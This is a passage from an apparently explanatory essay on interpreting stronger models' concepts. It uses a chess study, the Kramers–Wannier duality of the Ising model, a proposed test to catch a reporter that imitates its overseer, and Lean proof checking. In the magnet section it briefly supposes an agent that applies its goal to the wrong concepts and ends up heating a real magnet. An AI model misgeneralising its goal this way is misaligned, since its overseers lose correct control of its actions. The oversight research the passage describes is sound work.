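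Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
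| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. The usual formula applied to the published counts gives at least 0.32, so the gain is probably less than three standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by their figure. That is still decent evidence of improvement for such a small group.

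The result is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. No comparison group studied random AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who already search for unobvious ideas. Players can also learn a concept without choosing the move that reflects it. The earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose another.

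The main difficulty is that nobody has an independent statement of the concepts. The grandmasters saw examples without labels, and the written descriptions are the researchers' attempts, which they say may not capture the concepts fully. If a player fails a puzzle, we can't tell whether the failure came from the player, the examples or the direction in the activations.

### Two magnets with one dictionary

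In physics, we sometimes know how to translate completely between two descriptions before anyone trains a network. The changes of variables for springs and planets are translations of this kind, but they pair each state in one description with a state in the other. A stronger model's concepts may not match ours as neatly. In 1941, Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found a translation without such a pairing in the Ising model, the grid of spins that phase classifiers are often trained on.

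Let K = 1/T, where T is the temperature. For two neighbouring spins s and s′, the product ss′ is +1 or −1, so

e^(Kss′) = cosh K · (1 + ss′ tanh K).

The partition function Z(K) is the sum over all configurations of the product of these factors, one for each bond between neighbours. When we multiply the factors out and sum over the spins, any term that contains some spin an odd number of times cancels. The bonds in the remaining terms form closed loops. For N spins and 2N bonds,

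Z(K) = 2^N (cosh K)^(2N) × (sum over loops of (tanh K)^length).

We can also describe a configuration by drawing a wall wherever two neighbours disagree. On a second grid through the centres of the squares, these walls form closed loops too. At another value K*, each unit of wall contributes a factor e^(−2K*), so

Z(K*) = 2 e^(2NK*) × (sum over loops of e^(−2K* × length)).

On a very large grid the two sums are the same if tanh K = e^(−2K*), which rearranges to

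sinh 2K · sinh 2K* = 1.

K* falls as K rises, so the relation pairs every hot magnet with a cold one. A magnet at T = 5 has a partner at about T* = 1.23. The two temperatures are equal only if sinh 2K = 1, which gives T = 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.27. If the magnet has just one transition, it must occur at this temperature.

The dictionary also translates individual quantities. Write σ for the spins of the partner magnet, which sit at the centres of the squares. For two neighbours s and s′, let σ and σ′ be the partner spins on either side of the bond between them. Multiplying by ss′ swaps the weights for using and not using that bond in a loop, and a factor e^(−2K*σσ′) does the same to the walls. With angle brackets for averages,

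⟨ss′⟩ = ⟨e^(−2K*σσ′)⟩.

At T* = 1.23, the factor is 0.197 when the two partner spins agree and 5.07 when they disagree. They disagree at about 0.34% of bonds, so the average factor is 0.214, exactly the value of ⟨ss′⟩ at T = 5. For spins further apart, we multiply together the factors for all the bonds along a path between them.

A single spin s has no counterpart among the σ, and no one-to-one relabelling of configurations connects the two magnets. Such a relabelling would preserve the information required to specify a configuration, which is about 0.94 bits per spin for the hot magnet and about 0.02 for the cold one. De Blanc's search for a near-invertible map between states would therefore fail here, as would a search for a conjugacy. The natural latent theorem doesn't apply directly either, because the two descriptions don't share their observables.

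Matching concepts by resemblance leads to serious errors. At T = 5 the spins are close to random, while the partner's are almost all aligned, so each magnet's order parameter is nonzero where the other's is zero. Suppose an agent that aims to keep the spins aligned starts to think in terms of the partner magnet. If it applies its goal to the partner's spins, it will try to lower T* by heating the real magnet.

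### Catching an imitator

The duality could serve as a test of a reporter in the following way. This is a proposal, with a human overseer who deliberately uses a crude approximation:

1. Train a network on snapshots of cold magnets at known temperatures.
2. Train a reporter to answer questions about the hot partners from the network's activations. Take the correct answers from the overseer, and only for T = 5 and above.
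3. Ask the reporter about temperatures closer to the transition.

For neighbouring spins, the overseer could approximate ⟨ss′⟩ by tanh K + 2 tanh³ K, which counts the direct bond between them and the two detours round the adjacent squares. At T = 5 this gives 0.213, close to the true 0.214. At the transition it gives 0.556, but the true value is 1/√2, or about 0.707. That value follows from the dictionary, because the two magnets have the same average when K = K*, and the formula becomes ⟨ss′⟩ = √2 − ⟨ss′⟩.

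A reporter that has learned to translate should answer about 0.707, and one that has learned to imitate the overseer should answer 0.556. The imitator has a slight advantage in training because the overseer's answers are slightly wrong. A reporter whose translation is unrestricted can always work out the magnet's physics itself, so the researcher also needs a control for that. If the reporter scores just as well with an untrained network, or when the researcher pairs each hot magnet with the wrong cold one, its answers are little evidence of what the network has learned.

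One limit of such a test is that a 4 × 4 grid has only 65,536 configurations, so a reporter could memorise much of what it needs. The two loop sums also differ slightly on a small grid that wraps around, because some loops in the first sum circle the grid and match no set of walls. These problems shrink on larger grids, but the system remains far simpler than anything an overseer would worry about.

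The square grid is also an unusually symmetric case, since its partner is another square grid with the same kind of spins. In three dimensions, the Ising model's partner is an Ising gauge theory, which has gauge freedom and spins on the edges. That would be a harder test because even the number of variables differs.

Physicists can check the answers because they already have the concepts on both sides of the duality. The test suits networks trained only on snapshots, since a language model may have read about the duality and recite it. It is one of the straightforward cases that Christiano described, and success would not show that a method works on concepts nobody has. Failure would be more informative, because if a method can't connect two magnets when a short, exact dictionary exists, there is little reason to trust it with a system whose dictionary is unknown.

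### Checking a proof without translating it

For some questions, people may not need a translation of a stronger model's concepts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three the next day after a sign error turned up in a proof, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

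Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises even if no mathematician understands the idea behind the proof. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) also distinguishes checking a proof from understanding its ideas. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted said people still need time to understand the work and fit it into existing mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI acknowledges some proofs of the results without a Lean version may contain errors.

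This works because the theorem is stated in human terms, however strange the proof. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, since a wrong definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one. Lean could verify the Kramers–Wannier relation in the same way, but it couldn't establish that a particular network stores a hot magnet as its cold partner, because that claim is about activations and needs experiments. It is harder still to determine whether someone has taped a photograph over a camera lens, because that question has no formal statement for Lean to check.
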